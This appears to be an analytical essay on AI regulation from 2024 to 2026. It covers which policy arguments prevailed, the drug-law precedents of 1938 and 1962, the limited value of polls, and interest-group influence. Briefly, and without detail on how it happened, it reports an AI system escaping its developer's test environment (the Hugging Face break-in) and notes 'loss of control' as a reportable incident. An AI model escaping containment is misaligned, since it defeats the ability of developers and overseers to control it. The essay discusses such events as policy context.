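| Decision | Arguments on the winning side | Arguments on the losing side |
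|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | Harm to innovation; regulate uses, not models | Severe harm is near |
| SB 53 signed, 2025 | Rules build trust; waiting will be too late | Patchwork |
| Moratorium deleted, 2025 | Present harms, especially to children | Patchwork; losing to China |
| Executive order, 2025 | Patchwork; losing to China | Present harms, except to children |
| Colorado rewrite, 2026 | Compliance cost; patchwork | Present harms (discrimination) |
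| EU delay, 2026 | Compliance cost; standards not ready | Present harms |
| Connecticut's SB 5, 2026 | Present harms | Patchwork |
| House bill, June to November 2026 | Severe harm is near; states must stay free to act | Patchwork, in part |

The patchwork argument has persuaded the president more than legislators. Protecting children is the most dependable argument for a rule, since even the executive order allowed for it. Predicting that existing policy will continue also works well, because no sweeping new duty and no sweeping ban on state laws has taken effect in the United States. This prediction is ambiguous in Colorado, though, where "existing policy" could mean either the enacted law or the absence of any rule that businesses yet had to obey.

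### Does only disaster bring regulation?

People on both sides of the AI debate often assume that lawmakers act only after a catastrophe, and they most often cite American drug law as evidence. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company had not tested whether the mixture was safe, and no law required it to. The medicine killed 105 patients, 34 of them children. Inspectors could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

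Congress passed a new drug law the following June that required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But officials had been trying to replace the old law since 1933, and their bill had stalled for years. The deaths led Congress to add the safety review and pass the bill.

Thalidomide had a similar effect. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about high prices, and by June 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened his bill. In July *The Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed a much stronger law within three months. Its most important requirement, proof that a drug works, came from Kefauver's inquiry and had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The law left out his proposals on patents and prices.

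Both disasters sped up bills that already existed. This fits the argument by Baumgartner and colleagues that a crisis helps advocates who have a proposal ready, but may otherwise pass without any change in policy. The steamboat explosion of April 1838 also led to a law within months, though a weak one.

The claim that only disaster brings regulation is false as stated. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and California passed SB 53, both without a disaster. Disasters can also fail to produce laws. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general data security law.

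#### What the 2026 incidents and the midterms changed

The incidents of 2026 have so far changed what officials say more than what the law requires. In early June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the president ordered a system of voluntary federal reviews for new frontier models. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced in July, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, pointed out that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week" (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

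The break-in cannot explain most of the bill, which grew out of the June draft. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident and does not require, as SB 53 does, that someone be hurt. If the bill itself is as broad, a developer might have to report a future episode like the one at Hugging Face.

Congress still did not act. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported that by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. That week the heads of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a plan that relied on industry self-regulation. In California, Newsom signed bills creating a system of independent AI audits, but legislators had introduced them in early 2025,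 long before the incidents.

It may be too early to judge the effect of the Hugging Face break-in, which became public less than five months ago. Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the sulfanilamide deaths. But nobody died in the break-in, and voters and legislators react less to a hacked computer system than to poisoned children. The midterms have had a clearer effect, since the stronger protection for state laws appeared two weeks after Democrats won the House. People voted for many reasons, so the result does not show that they wanted that protection.

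### What polls can forecast

Most Americans favour AI rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried that it would go too far. In September 2025, Gallup reported that 80 percent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed.

Public support for regulation stays high every year, so it can't explain why some bills pass and others fail. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though campaigners' polls had found strong support for it. Polls were a better guide to what happened to the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. A survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, found voters against it by about three to one, and the Senate removed it weeks later. But the House had passed it in May.

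Politicians can ignore a majority that does not vote on the issue. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody named AI. Pollsters also ask about principles, while legislators argue over audits, revenue thresholds and preemption clauses, and most people have no settled view on those details.

In research on other subjects, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the positions of leading interest groups predicted policy outcomes substantially better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). This result and the finding that richer sides win only about half the time can both be true if well-funded groups often oppose each other, as they do over AI, where Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future have paid for rival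 campaigns. A forecaster would then learn more from which organisations have changed sides, as Public Knowledge did in July, than from another poll showing that most people want AI to be safe.
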